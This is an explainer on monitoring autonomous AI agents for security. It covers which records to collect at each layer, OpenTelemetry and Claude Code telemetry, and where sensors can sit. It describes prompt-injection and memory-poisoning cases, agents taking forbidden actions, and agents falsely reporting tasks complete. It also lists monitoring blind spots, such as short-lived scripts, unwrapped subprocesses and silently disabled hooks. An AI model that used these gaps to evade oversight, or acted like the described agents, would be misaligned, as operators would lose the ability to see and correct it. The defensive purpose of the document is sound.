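# End-to-end security monitoring of autonomous AI systems: what to record, how to join it, and what it costs

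## What does it mean to monitor every layer of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, which are programs and services for tasks such as reading files, searching databases and sending messages. End-to-end security monitoring of an agent means collecting records from every part of the system it runs in, joining them, and searching them for signs of an attack or a fault. Companies have monitored their servers and networks in roughly this way for decades. With an agent, however, a model decides during the task which programs to start and where to send data, so engineers cannot predict its behaviour by reading the source code.

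Governments have begun to ask for this kind of monitoring. In ASD's ACSC's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) followed in October, with ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. (NIST is the US standards institute, NSA the National Security Agency and CISA the US cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies must use for AI since an executive order of September 2026.)

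### The agent loop and the parts around it

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, which is software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and tracks the task's progress. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) finds the same basic design in most popular coding agents, with a model for reasoning, a framework that executes tools, and a control loop that connects the two.

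Suppose a company sets an agent to read the week's invoices in a shared mailbox and email a summary to the finance manager. The harness assembles the first prompt from standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model outputs a request for a tool call, such as "search the mailbox for invoices since Monday". The harness runs the search, appends the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model as the next prompt. The model then outputs requests to open the attachments one by one and, once it has all the figures, a request to use the email tool. After the email is sent, the model writes a closing message that requests no tool, and the loop stops. A longer task is mostly more turns of this loop of prompt, model output, tool call and result.

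A layer is a level of the system at which someone can observe activity. Even the harmless invoice task touches nine layers, extending well beyond the model and the harness.

| Layer | What it consists of | What the invoice task does there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model, often on a provider's servers. It may write out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before it answers | Reads each prompt, picks the next tool call, drafts the summary |
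| Harness | The software that builds prompts, runs tool calls and keeps state | Runs perhaps a dozen turns of the loop |
| Memory and retrieval | Notes from earlier tasks, and documents that a search adds to the prompt | Looks up what each supplier usually charges |
| Tools | Programs and services the agent can call, many of them from third parties | Searches mail, extracts text from PDFs, sends the email |
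| Other agents | Helpers that the agent starts or exchanges messages with | Hands the foreign-currency invoices to a sub-agent |
| Operating system | Processes and files on the machine | Starts a PDF converter, which writes a temporary file |
| Network | Connections to other machines | Connects to the model provider and the mail service |
| Identities | The accounts, keys and tokens that the agent presents to services | Presents a token that permits reading and sending mail |
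| Cloud account | The rented machines and storage, with their permissions and access logs | Hosts the agent and stores the attachments |

No standard defines this list. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the October practices call for monitoring the model, harness, host (the machine) and network. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, objects that those four leave out identities and tokens, the layer through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells products in this area, but the objection seems right for a company whose agents work in mail and payment systems. A thief who copies the invoice agent's token and uses it from his own computer bypasses the company's harness, host and network. He leaves traces only in the logs of the mail service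 and the token's issuer.

### Terms for the records

Telemetry consists of records that a running system produces, or that someone collects from it, for analysis elsewhere. A sensor is software that captures telemetry at one point in the system, such as a few extra lines of code in the harness or a small program in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each record describes one event, such as a model call, a file write or a network connection.

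Engineers use spans to record events that matter mainly for when they start and stop. Each span covers one timed step, and spans can nest. The two seconds that the PDF converter ran, for example, sit inside the slightly longer span of the tool call that started it. A trace is the linked record of one whole task, from the finance request to the sent email. Usage varies slightly. Snowflake's *Beyond the Prompt*, which describes the data company's own detector, uses "trace" for the underlying record of messages, tool calls, results and times, and "trajectory" for the ordered account of goals, decisions and actions that the detector reconstructs from it.

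Telemetry can describe a prompt without including its text, for example by recording only its length and time. Recording the text itself, along with outputs and tool arguments, is called content capture, and much of the debate over privacy is about this practice. Provenance is the recorded chain of causes behind a file, process or action. For example, it can show that a converter produced a temporary file and that a tool call caused the converter to run.

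A monitor reads the telemetry and raises alerts. It can be a one-line rule, such as "alert on any email to an address outside the company", a trained classifier, or another language model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI uses several kinds in sequence. First, classifiers that need little compute check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A reviewing model then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events, running code in an isolated environment if necessary.

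An overlay is a monitoring system that an operator adds to an existing agent system. It collects records from the system's layers but is not part of the agent. In NIST's security glossary, *overlay* has an unrelated meaning, a tailored set of security or privacy controls that refines a standard baseline. NIST is writing overlays of that kind for AI in its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. As of October 20, 2026, single-agent and multi-agent systems were still among the proposed use cases, and NIST had released a draft outline only for predictive AI.

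Coverage is the share of the agent's activity that produces records the overlay receives. It is hard to measure because activity that produces no record is also missing from any count of the total. It is also rarely complete, so operators who aim to monitor every layer mostly fall short. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that tools carry out many of an agent's actions and may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary. If the PDF reader in the invoice task is another company's web service, for example, the overlay receives a record that a file went out and text came back, but no record of where else the service may have sent the file.

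High coverage also doesn't guarantee that anyone can interpret the records. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. Monitorability depends on the model as well as the sensors. An overlay might capture an agent's entire chain of thought and still mislead its operators if the reasoning that drove the action never appeared there.

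### Observing, blocking and debugging

Monitoring in the strict sense only observes. A sensor records an action, such as sending an email, but does not stop it. Blocking requires a component that holds the action until a decision is made. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such design, in which a small program called a sidecar runs next to each agent and intercepts every request, message and outside call. The sidecar allows, redacts or denies each one, or asks the user for approval. It receives its rules from a control system that the agent cannot alter.

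If a sensor that only observes crashes, the operator loses records, but if a component that blocks actions crashes, the agent either stops working or acts unchecked, depending on the default its designers chose. One piece of equipment can do both jobs. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend sending an agent's network traffic through a monitored gateway, where the operator can read the traffic and cut it off. They list the means to block or terminate an agent quickly as a separate practice.

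Agents still need monitoring when fixed rules block some of their actions. As Tran and colleagues acknowledge, a fixed rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved destination but not from telling an approved one too much. The invoice agent is allowed to use the mail service, and whether a given email is proper depends on its contents and on who asked for it. Tran and colleagues propose adding checks that take context into account, which need much the same information as a monitor does.

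Developers were already collecting traces from agents to debug them and track quality before security teams took an interest. Security monitoring uses almost all the same records, but for a different purpose. A developer who is debugging wants to know why a task failed. Zheng and colleagues describe a research agent that called a web search tool with the wrong arguments, got an error, and kept repeating the same call, which wasted money but involved no attacker. Quality tracking measures how good the output is on average, so a sample of tasks is usually enough. Security monitoring has to allow for an adversary who knows about the sensors, and a sample may miss the one task in ten thousand that matters. An operator who reuses a debugging system for security inherits its gaps, which do more harm once an attacker is looking for them.

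### Four things a monitor looks for

Prompt injection is an attack peculiar to language models. An outsider places instructions in text that the agent will read during its work, and the model follows them. The harness puts instructions and data into the same prompt, and the model has no reliable way to tell which instructions its operator has authorized. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a phishing email that persuades an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the invoice task, the attack might be an instruction to forward the week's invoices to an outside address, written in white type on a white page. Attackers can also plant false information or instructions in an agent's long-term memory, which Tran and colleagues call memory poisoning. The cause may then be recorded in a trace from weeks before the effect. Malicious staff don't need to hide their instructions. In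 another of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access to the logs, so it deletes them, which destroys evidence an investigator would want.

The second thing is a compromised tool or a stolen credential. The agencies imagine a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. A malicious actor takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alert because they all run under a trusted identity and the audit log looks legitimate.

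AI agents can cause plenty of harm without an attacker. For example, one agent may misread a decimal point in an invoice, and a second agent that schedules payments from the first agent's summary would then pay the wrong amount. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* makes the general point that a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. Conventional security tools are little help with such failures because no program has broken an access rule.

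The last case is an agent that pursues its assigned task by forbidden means. The standard small example, which the agencies also use, is an agent that is told to maximise a server's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots. Larger cases have already occurred. TechRadar's contributor counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and he puts the true number above 80 by his own tally.

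NIST, NSA and CISA call serious cases of this sort "SI control incidents", and limit the term to significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. An agent that obeys a prompt injection is following an adversary's instructions, so that event falls under ordinary cybersecurity. The distinction helps in deciding what went wrong and who has to fix it, but it is little help to a monitor at the moment of the alert. An email full of invoices sent to an unknown address could result from any of the four causes, or it could be legitimate because a finance manager has started using a new accountant.

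### The semantic gap

To tell those cases apart, a monitor needs records of both what the agent was trying to do and what the machine did, and these come from different layers. The separation between them is called the semantic gap. Zheng and colleagues illustrate it with an agent assigned to tidy up code. While searching for documentation, the agent reads a web page containing a prompt injection and inserts a backdoor, a hidden way in for the attacker. A sensor in the harness records a successful "execute script" call, while one in the operating system records that a shell, the program that runs typed commands, wrote to a file.

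Both records are accurate but incomplete. The harness record gives the agent's declared purpose for the step, but everything the script does once it starts happens outside the harness. The operating system's record shows the write and the process responsible, but not what anyone had asked for. Building software consists largely of running scripts that write files, so both records would look the same on an ordinary day, and a rule that raised an alert on either event alone would go off at every build.

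Actions that look suspicious are often innocent, at least in Snowflake's internal data. Its staff reviewed 610 sessions that the company's detector had flagged. They confirmed 21 as real detections and classed 561, or 92%, as authorised engineering and security work, much of it defensive reviews, troubleshooting and permission checks. To tell the two groups apart, the reviewers had to check the original request, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome. The figures are a vendor's own, from one company with many engineers, and a review of flagged sessions cannot show how many bad ones the detector missed.

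For the backdoor, the deciding evidence would be the text of the web page, the model output immediately after it, and the contents of the file the shell wrote. These are in three different places, and nothing in the file write links it to the web page. Correlation means linking events from different layers that share a cause, and it can only use what the sensors recorded.

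## What has to be recorded at each layer?

An operator has to choose what to record before knowing what will go wrong. One way is to list the questions an investigator would ask about each layer, then identify the fields needed to answer them. The table does this for the layers of the invoice task. It also adds the person behind the task at the start, under whose authority the agent acts, and configuration at the end, because a changed setting can alter what happens at every other layer.

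| Layer | Fields to record | Question they answer | What goes unnoticed without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and delegated authority | Requester's fixed account ID, channel, task, limits on the agent, approvals | Who asked for this, and were they entitled to? | A stranger gives orders under the owner's display name |
| Prompts and assembled context | Standing instructions, request, tool descriptions, source and text (or hash) of each added passage | What had the model read when it acted? | An instruction hidden in an invoice |
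| Model calls | Model requested, model that answered, provider, response ID, token counts, stop reason | Which model made this choice? | A proxy swaps in a different model |
| Chain of thought and activations | Reasoning text, scores from classifiers that read activations | What reasons did the model write down, and was its internal state unusual? | A plan to get round a restriction in steps that each look routine |
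| Memory and retrieval | Search query, document IDs and versions, each memory write and its source | Where did this "fact" come from? | An instruction that an attacker planted weeks earlier |
| Tool calls and results | Tool name and version, call ID, arguments, result, permission decision | What did the agent attempt, and what came back? | A support agent looks up the wrong customer's payment details |
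| Messages between agents | Sender, recipient, parent task, text | Which agent passed this on? | One agent's misread decimal point becomes another agent's payment |
| Processes, files and network | Program, command line, parent process; file path and hash; destination and bytes sent | What did the machine do? | A script contacts a server that the tool call never mentioned |
| Identity and cloud control plane | Token ID, account, person it acts for, source address, operation, resource | Whose credentials did this, and from where? | A thief uses a copied token from his own computer |
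| Configuration and permissions | Old and new value, who changed it and when, regular snapshots of all settings | Was the agent allowed to do this last week? | A temporary permission that nobody withdrew |

A hash is a short value computed from a text or file. Any change to the content changes the hash, so an operator can detect an altered document without keeping a copy of the original. The cloud control plane is the interface through which a customer creates machines, issues keys and changes permissions.

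### Authority, context and reasoning

Display names are weak evidence of who gave an order. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a case from a red-team study by Natalie Shapira and colleagues in which a non-owner changed their display name to match the owner's, wrote to the agent in a new channel, and gained full control of it. A log that recorded only display names would attribute those orders to the owner. Recording account IDs would show that they came from a different account.

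Recording the account that a service sees is not enough either. If an agent uses a developer's token to query a database, the database records only that the developer's token read some customer data. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* recommends keeping three identities separate: the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving service authenticated. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, who wrote it, work for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and they based their advice on monitoring the company's own agents.

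The next thing to record is the context that the harness assembles for the model, of which the user's request is often a small part. According to Levine and colleagues, system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) made up 69% of all input tokens in the traces that Datadog analysed for a 2026 report. Third parties write many of the tool descriptions in the context. If the company behind a PDF tool, or an attacker who has broken into it, adds an instruction to the tool's description, the model reads that instruction on every turn, even though it appears in no user message or document.

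Reasoning text is the only record that can show an intention before the agent acts on it. For example, an agent whose download fails might write that the proxy blocks the site and that it will try another route, but the request that follows could look like any other. Operators who run the model themselves can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Keeping all of them is rarely practical, because a model with 80 internal stages that each output 8,192 two-byte numbers produces about 1.3 megabytes per token. It is more realistic to record the score from a classifier that reads the activations, along with the classifier and model versions, because the same score may mean something different for the next version of the model.

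For memory and retrieval, the version of a document has to be recorded as well as its name. In another of the cases that Maiti retells, an outsider persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" and keep it in an online file that the outsider could edit. The agent's memory held only a link to the file. The outsider later added "holidays" to the file, with instructions for how to behave on each, and the agent tried to shut down other agents, remove users from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. Because the link in memory stayed the same, a log of memory writes would have no entry for the edit, but a hash of the file recorded at each reading would show that the file had changed.

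### Tools, machines and accounts

Tool records must include both the request and the result, and the result must come from the tool or the system it acted on. Shapira's group also found agents that reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Rejected calls must be recorded too. A support agent that asks for one customer's payment details and is refused has done no damage, but twenty such attempts in an hour suggest that somebody is steering it.

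Some harmful actions happen outside any tool call. Datadog's researchers analysed a malicious skill (a file of instructions and commands for a particular job) for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Before the harness passed the skill to the model, it ran commands embedded in the file, which fetched the developer's GitHub token and sent it to the attacker. The model then read the skill and refused to follow it, but the token had already been sent. As Levine and colleagues point out, records of the model's inputs and outputs would not capture the theft and would show the model behaving well. A process record of the command and a network record of the connection would show what happened.

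Network records can also reveal agents the operator doesn't know about. Datadog routes requests to model providers through an approved gateway, but its staff found applications that contacted providers such as OpenAI directly. An inventory built from gateway traffic would have left out those applications.

The most important records at the cloud control plane are of actions whose effects outlast the task. Suppose the invoice agent has more cloud permissions than it needs, and an injected instruction makes it create a second access key. The trace ends when the summary email goes out, but the key keeps working. An investigator would start from the record of the key's creation, which names the account that requested it.

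### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Fields are easier to search and join if every product gives them the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for telemetry, has semantic conventions that specify how to name each kind of span and which fields, or attributes, it should carry. Its conventions for generative AI cover several of the layers above.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each call to a model. It requires two attributes, the type of operation (such as `chat`) and the provider. It recommends also recording the model requested, the model that produced the response, the response ID, the reason the model stopped, and the input and output token counts, as well as a conversation ID where one is available. Recording both models is useful for security because a proxy can pass a request on to another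 company's model, and the specification warns that the provider attribute reflects only the information available to the recording software.

Each tool call gets an `execute_tool` span, which records the tool's name, type and description and an ID for the call. A separate retrieval span can list the documents a search returned, each with an identifier and a relevance score. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds `invoke_agent`, which covers one run of an agent and records the agent's ID, name and version. It has one form for agents that run as a remote service and another for agents that run inside the application. An `invoke_workflow` span can group the runs of several agents. The invoice task would produce one `invoke_agent` span containing perhaps a dozen model calls and a dozen tool calls.

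Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, developers should not record instructions, inputs, outputs, or the arguments and results of tool calls unless the operator opts in. With the default settings, the trace of the invoice task would show that `send_email` ran at a certain time, but not who received the email or what it contained. That default is sensible for finding slow calls, but a monitor that looks for stolen invoices needs at least the recipient.

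The conventions also have gaps that changing the settings cannot fill. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, observes that the agent attributes identify which software ran but not who authorised it or under what limits. The conventions therefore have no standard fields for the first row of the table above. The specification as it stood in April 2026 lists nine types of operation, none of which is a write to memory or a decision to allow or refuse a tool call. Operators who want those records have to define the fields themselves.

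The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are not final. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* redirects readers of the old pages to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and says that by 21 August the new repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had made no official release. According to Greptime (2026), a database company that has traced the version history, version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Software built for version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep its old output unless the operator switches it to the new format, so two agents in one company can both follow the conventions and still use different names for the same attribute. A detection rule that filters on the new name would miss the older agent's records without reporting an error.

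### What Claude Code exports

Claude Code runs on developers' own machines, where it edits files and runs commands. It can send telemetry to any system that accepts OpenTelemetry's protocol, but it uses its own event names. The security team at Elastic, which makes search and logging software, collects these events from the company's engineers. Niemi lists five types in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*.

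| Event | What it records |
|---|---|
| `user_prompt` | Length of the prompt, and its text if the operator enables this |
| `api_request` | Model, estimated cost, token counts, duration |
| `tool_decision` | Tool name, whether the call was accepted or rejected, where the decision came from |
| `tool_result` | Tool name, success or failure, duration, size of the input and the result |
| `api_error` | Error message, status code, number of attempts |

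Every event also carries the user's email address (`user.email`), the organisation (`organization.id`), the session (`session.id`) and a counter that helps to put events in order (`event.sequence`). All events that follow from the same prompt share a `prompt.id`, so searching for one value returns the request and the model calls and tool results it set off.

Niemi's list was incomplete by October 2026. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the product's documentation page, still describes all five events and the same identity and session fields, but Anthropic now defines at least 23 event types. Several of the additions fill gaps in the table of layers. `permission_mode_changed` records a switch between permission modes, such as from one that asks before each action to one that skips permission checks. `mcp_server_connection` records connections to tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP),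 a common standard for linking agents to tools. `plugin_loaded` and `hook_registered` list the add-ons and automatic scripts present at the start of a session. `compaction` records when the harness shortened a long conversation to make room, which an investigator would want to know because a rule from early in the conversation may have dropped out of the context. Refusals also have their own event, because they arrive as successful responses and a count of errors would miss them.

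The documentation contains some traps for anyone who writes detection rules:

- Claude Code logs a `user_prompt` event even for turns that it starts on its own, so the event does not prove that a person typed anything.
- The sequence counter restarts with each new process. In a resumed session, a later event can have a lower number than an earlier one, and Anthropic advises sorting by timestamp first.
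- A rejected tool call produces a `tool_decision` event but no `tool_result`, so a dashboard built on results alone would show calls that ran and failed but leave out the rejected ones.
- When an operator turns on logging of tool arguments, the `tool_input` field cuts any value longer than 512 characters.
- In channel sessions of Claude Tag, which lets staff call on Claude from Slack, the agent works under an identity that the whole organisation shares. The user fields do not show who called on it, and an investigator would have to look in Slack.

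Claude Code's events contain little of the model's reasoning, so an operator who relies on them will have almost nothing for the chain-of-thought row of the table. The event for the model's replies leaves out thinking blocks, and Claude Code redacts the reasoning in the copies of raw requests and responses that it can attach to events.

### Security-event formats

Security teams usually store logs in a common event format, such as the widely used Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework or Elastic Common Schema, so that a login or a file write has the same field names whichever product recorded it. Elastic's template for agent records loads the company's standard field definitions, but Niemi and his colleagues still had to define 11 fields themselves. By default, the database stored costs and token counts as text labels, which it could filter but not add up. Tool arguments arrived as a single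 block of text that the team had to parse. The team listed separate fields for commands and tool names as a future improvement that would make detection rules easier to write.

Panther, a vendor of security-log software, publishes its own schema for Claude Code events and refers users to Anthropic's documentation for the fields in each event type. A company that switches between these products would probably have to rewrite its detection rules, even though the agent and its events stay the same. So would a company that adds a second brand of coding agent.

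### Permission drift

Permission drift is the gradual divergence between what an agent is allowed to do and what its operator approved. It usually happens through small, reasonable decisions, such as a developer telling Claude Code "yes, and don't ask again" for a type of command. According to Anthropic, in interactive Claude Code the `tool_decision` event for that choice has the source `user_permanent`, but every later call under the saved rule has the source `config`. The same label covers company policy, project settings, start-up options and inherently safe tools, without indicating which applied. Only the first record therefore shows when the standing permission began, and an operator who deletes it after 30 days cannot tell from the later records that the permission came from one developer's choice. Recent versions of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for its desktop app, also record the permission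 mode in force with tool decisions and, for some calls, the verdict of an automatic classifier.

Auditing for drift starts from a baseline, a saved copy of each agent's approved settings. A scanner reads the actual settings at regular intervals and reports every difference from the baseline. Someone then either approves the difference and updates the baseline or reverses the change. The scans work best alongside records of individual changes, which can show that someone opened a permission at noon and closed it before the midnight scan. The scans are still needed to find changes that no sensor logged.

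Maiti, who is head of trust at the healthcare company Commure and also runs a security firm, describes such an audit of nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The auditor was an AI agent that could log in to all nine machines. It looked for exposed passwords and keys, checked file permissions, compared settings across the fleet, and confirmed that each agent had the current rules against prompt injection. The first audit, on 11 March 2026, found four high-severity problems on three machines. One start-up file contained 12 credentials, including a GitHub token and keys for the company's model provider. On two machines, any user or program could read the file that held all of the agent's credentials. The fourth problem was another exposed key for the model provider. The auditor fixed all four the same day. Some medium-severity problems, mostly token files scattered around the agents'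 working folders, remained open.

The case shows that basic errors occur in a sensitive setting and that a simple scan finds them. It is weaker evidence of drift over time, because Maiti reports the state of the machines on one day, and it is unclear whether the credential files were once private or had been readable from the start. He calls the study a 90-day deployment, but the dates in the paper run from 3 February to 11 March, which is 36 days. Maiti is the only author and designed the system himself, and the same agent found the faults, fixed them and checked the fixes. The fix for the start-up files also saved backups of the old versions, which would still contain the keys, and Maiti does not mention replacing the keys.

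The nine machines also ran different releases of Node.js, the program that runs the agents' code. The exact version of a program can matter a great deal. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that passes requests from applications to model providers. Levine and colleagues note that a list of models would not have shown which applications used the package. They recommend an inventory for each agent that covers its owner, exact model version, tools, connected services and dependencies, and where each came from.

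### One tool call in four records

Suppose the invoice agent has finished its summary and calls the email tool. The call might leave these records at four layers (the values are invented).

```
HARNESS (execute_tool span)
  time          09:14:07.210 to 09:14:08.530
  tool          send_email
  call ID       call_58
  arguments     to: finance.manager@firm.example
                subject: Invoices, week 41
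                attachments: none
  result        sent

OPERATING SYSTEM (process start)
  time          09:14:07.265
  program       /opt/tools/mail_client
  process       4127, started by 4102 (harness)
  account       svc-invoice

NETWORK (connection)
  time          09:14:07.410
  process       4127
  destination   mail.firm.example, port 443
  bytes sent    2,310,448

MAIL SERVICE (audit log)
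  time          09:14:08.390
  token         tok_a91, issued to invoice-agent for m.okafor
  operation     send message 6620
  recipients    finance.manager@firm.example
                archive@collector.example (blind copy)
  attachments   7
```

The harness record shows that the agent sent a plain summary to one person. The mail service's log shows a second recipient and seven attachments, and 2.3 megabytes left the machine, far too much for a few paragraphs of text. A compromised email tool could cause this mismatch by taking the agent's arguments, adding a blind-copied recipient and the week's invoices, and reporting that it sent the message. The model's prompts and reasoning would contain no trace of the theft, because the tool would have changed the email after the model called it.

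The process record connects the other records by showing that the harness started process 4127, which then opened the connection to the mail service. Only the harness record contains the call ID, so an investigator has to match the mail service's log to that record by time, account and recipient.

### A minimum set and a full set

The cases above suggest two levels of recording. The minimum set should let an investigator establish what happened and on whose authority. The full set should also help establish why, which mostly requires recording text. No standard defines either set, and the division in this table is a judgement.

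| Layer | Minimum set | The full set adds |
|---|---|---|
| Person and delegated authority | Account ID of the requester, ID and version of the agent, task ID | Limits of the delegation, each approval and what the approver saw |
| Prompts and context | Source and hash of each part | Full text, including tool descriptions |
| Model calls | Model that answered, response ID, token counts, stop reason, refusals | Sampling settings, raw requests and responses |
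| Chain of thought and activations | Nothing | Reasoning text, classifier scores |
| Memory and retrieval | Document IDs and hashes, every memory write with its source | Text of the documents and memories |
| Tool calls | Name, call ID, permission decision and outcome of every call; arguments of calls that change something or send data out | All arguments and results |
| Messages between agents | Sender, recipient, parent task | Full text |
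| Processes, files and network | Process starts with their parents, file writes, outbound destinations and bytes | File reads, hashes of written files, content of traffic at the gateway |
| Identity and cloud control plane | Each use of the agent's tokens, and every change to keys, machines and permissions | Every read of stored data |
| Configuration and permissions | Each change with its author, a daily snapshot | Versions and origins of all tools and dependencies |

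Unlike OpenTelemetry's defaults, the minimum set includes the arguments of any call that changes something or sends data out. Without them, an operator could not tell whether an email went to the finance manager or to a thief. The main weakness of the minimum set is that it stores hashes in place of text. If a malicious invoice caused the agent to leak data, the investigator can hash every file in the mailbox, find the match, and read the instruction in it. But if the instruction came from a web page that the attacker has since taken down, the investigator has no text to hash and may never find the cause.

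## Where can the sensors be placed, and what does each one see?

An operator can place a sensor only where someone grants access, and no single place produces all the fields in the minimum set. The seven common collection points are code inside the agent framework, hooks and export in a finished harness, a gateway, the kernel, the network, the audit logs of cloud services, and the model provider's own systems. They differ in what they record, whose cooperation they need, how easily a software update breaks them, and whether they can stop an action as well as record it.

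### Code added to the agent framework

Many companies build agents with a framework, a library such as LangChain or AutoGen that supplies the loop and handles tools. The most direct sensor is extra code in the same program. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) adds this code without editing the agent. When the agent's Python program starts, AgentTrace replaces each of the agent's public methods with a wrapper of the same name. The wrapper logs a "start" event with a summary of the arguments, calls the original method, and then logs "complete" or "error". It separately logs any marked stretch of reasoning in the model's reply. OpenTelemetry's own tools patch common libraries for web requests, databases and caches, so each call through them produces a span with its URL or query.

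This collection point gives the fullest account of which agent called which tool, with what arguments, and as part of which step. It can also record messages that agents inside one program exchange without using a network. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that logs a "send" and a "receive" span for each handoff, for example from a planning agent to a coding agent. The tool requires developers to mark a few workflow boundaries by hand.

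Wrappers cover only the instrumented program. If the agent runs a shell command, the wrapper records the command and the text it returns, but any program the shell starts runs without wrappers. Someone who controls the agent's code has to install the sensor and repair it when the framework changes. Zheng and colleagues, who built AgentSight, call this kind of instrumentation brittle for that reason.

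Code in this position can block calls. It can also alter them, as the fault-injection tool is designed to do. AgentTrace only observes calls. AlSayyad and colleagues designed it so that a logging failure never stops the agent, which suits debugging but means the agent can keep running unrecorded.

### Hooks and built-in export

With a finished product such as Claude Code, the customer doesn't write the harness and can add sensors inside it only through the interfaces the vendor provides. One is built-in export, which sends out the events described in the previous section but cannot block anything. In Claude Code, export is off until the operator enables it and chooses at least one kind of data to send.

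A hook can block a tool call before it runs. Hooks are commands that the user supplies and the harness runs at fixed points in the loop, such as just before a tool call. In Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can also be a web endpoint, an MCP tool call, a prompt to a model, or a sub-agent. One of Anthropic's example hooks searches each shell command for `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, and denies the call if it finds a match. Otherwise the hook returns no decision, and the call goes on to the usual permission check. *YUL* (2026), a paper on supply-chain security for coding agents, explains that when a hook denies a call, the model receives the hook's message in place of a result and can try again with a corrected call.

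Hooks are not fully reliable. The harness starts the hook every time, but the hook can crash or time out. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), on most events the action then goes ahead unless the operator has configured otherwise. A hook that runs after a tool call can record it but can't undo its effects. The `rm -rf` hook reads only the command the model requested, so it would allow `./cleanup.sh` whatever that script contained.

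An update can disable a hook without warning. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a study of cost control, tested hooks meant to refuse shell commands that mentioned GitHub. Version 0.153.1 of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, accepted the configuration but never ran the hooks in those tests. An operator who checked only the settings file would have believed the sensor worked.

Products also differ in the signals they offer. *Introducing Beacon*, a post by justindsouza for the vendor Asymptote, lists OpenTelemetry export for Claude Code and Codex but hooks for the Cursor editor. A company that uses all three needs an adapter for each kind of signal and has to test each adapter after every update.

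### A gateway for model and tool traffic

A gateway is a server that the operator places between the agent and the services it uses. The operator configures the agent to send model requests to the gateway's address instead of the model provider's. The gateway decrypts each request, logs or checks it, and forwards it over a new encrypted connection. The harness usually resends the whole conversation at every turn, so a model gateway receives the model's full context as well as its reply. If the provider stores the conversation on its own servers, as some can, each request carries only the new part. A second gateway can do the same for calls to remote tools.

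The gateway works with any framework that lets the operator change the address, and it can refuse requests as well as log them. It breaks when a provider changes its message format, although often only the parsing fails and traffic still gets through. It receives information about activity on the agent's own machine only through what the harness reports to the model. It also misses programs that connect directly to outside services, such as the applications that Datadog's staff found contacting model providers, so the operator needs a firewall to block connections that bypass the gateway.

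### Kernel sensors and eBPF

Every program has to send the kernel a request, called a system call, to start another program, open a file or make a connection. A sensor in the kernel can record these calls whatever language or framework the program uses.

Some simpler sensors work from outside the kernel by listing the running processes at regular intervals. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) presents one that works on Linux, macOS and Windows. It misses any process that starts and ends between two listings. If the listings are 250 milliseconds apart, a script that runs for 10 milliseconds has about a 1 in 25 chance of appearing in one. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) identifies scripts that finish within milliseconds as one way for a compromised agent to avoid detection.

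With eBPF, the kernel runs the sensor at the moment of each event, so short-lived processes leave records too. AgentSight shows how this works for an agent:

1. Someone with administrator rights loads a small program into the kernel. Before it can run, a part of the kernel called the verifier analyses it and rejects it if it might loop forever or touch memory it shouldn't. As Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, explains, this prevents the sensor from crashing or hanging the machine, but it also restricts what the sensor can compute.
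2. The sensor attaches to points in the kernel's code. AgentSight uses a tracepoint, a fixed marker, to record each program start. It uses kprobes, which can attach to almost any kernel function, to record file opens and network connections.
3. Prompts pass through the kernel already encrypted, so AgentSight also attaches probes to the encryption library that the agent uses, such as OpenSSL. The agent hands its plain text to a function called `SSL_write` and gets the decrypted reply from `SSL_read`. The probes copy the prompt before encryption and the reply after decryption.
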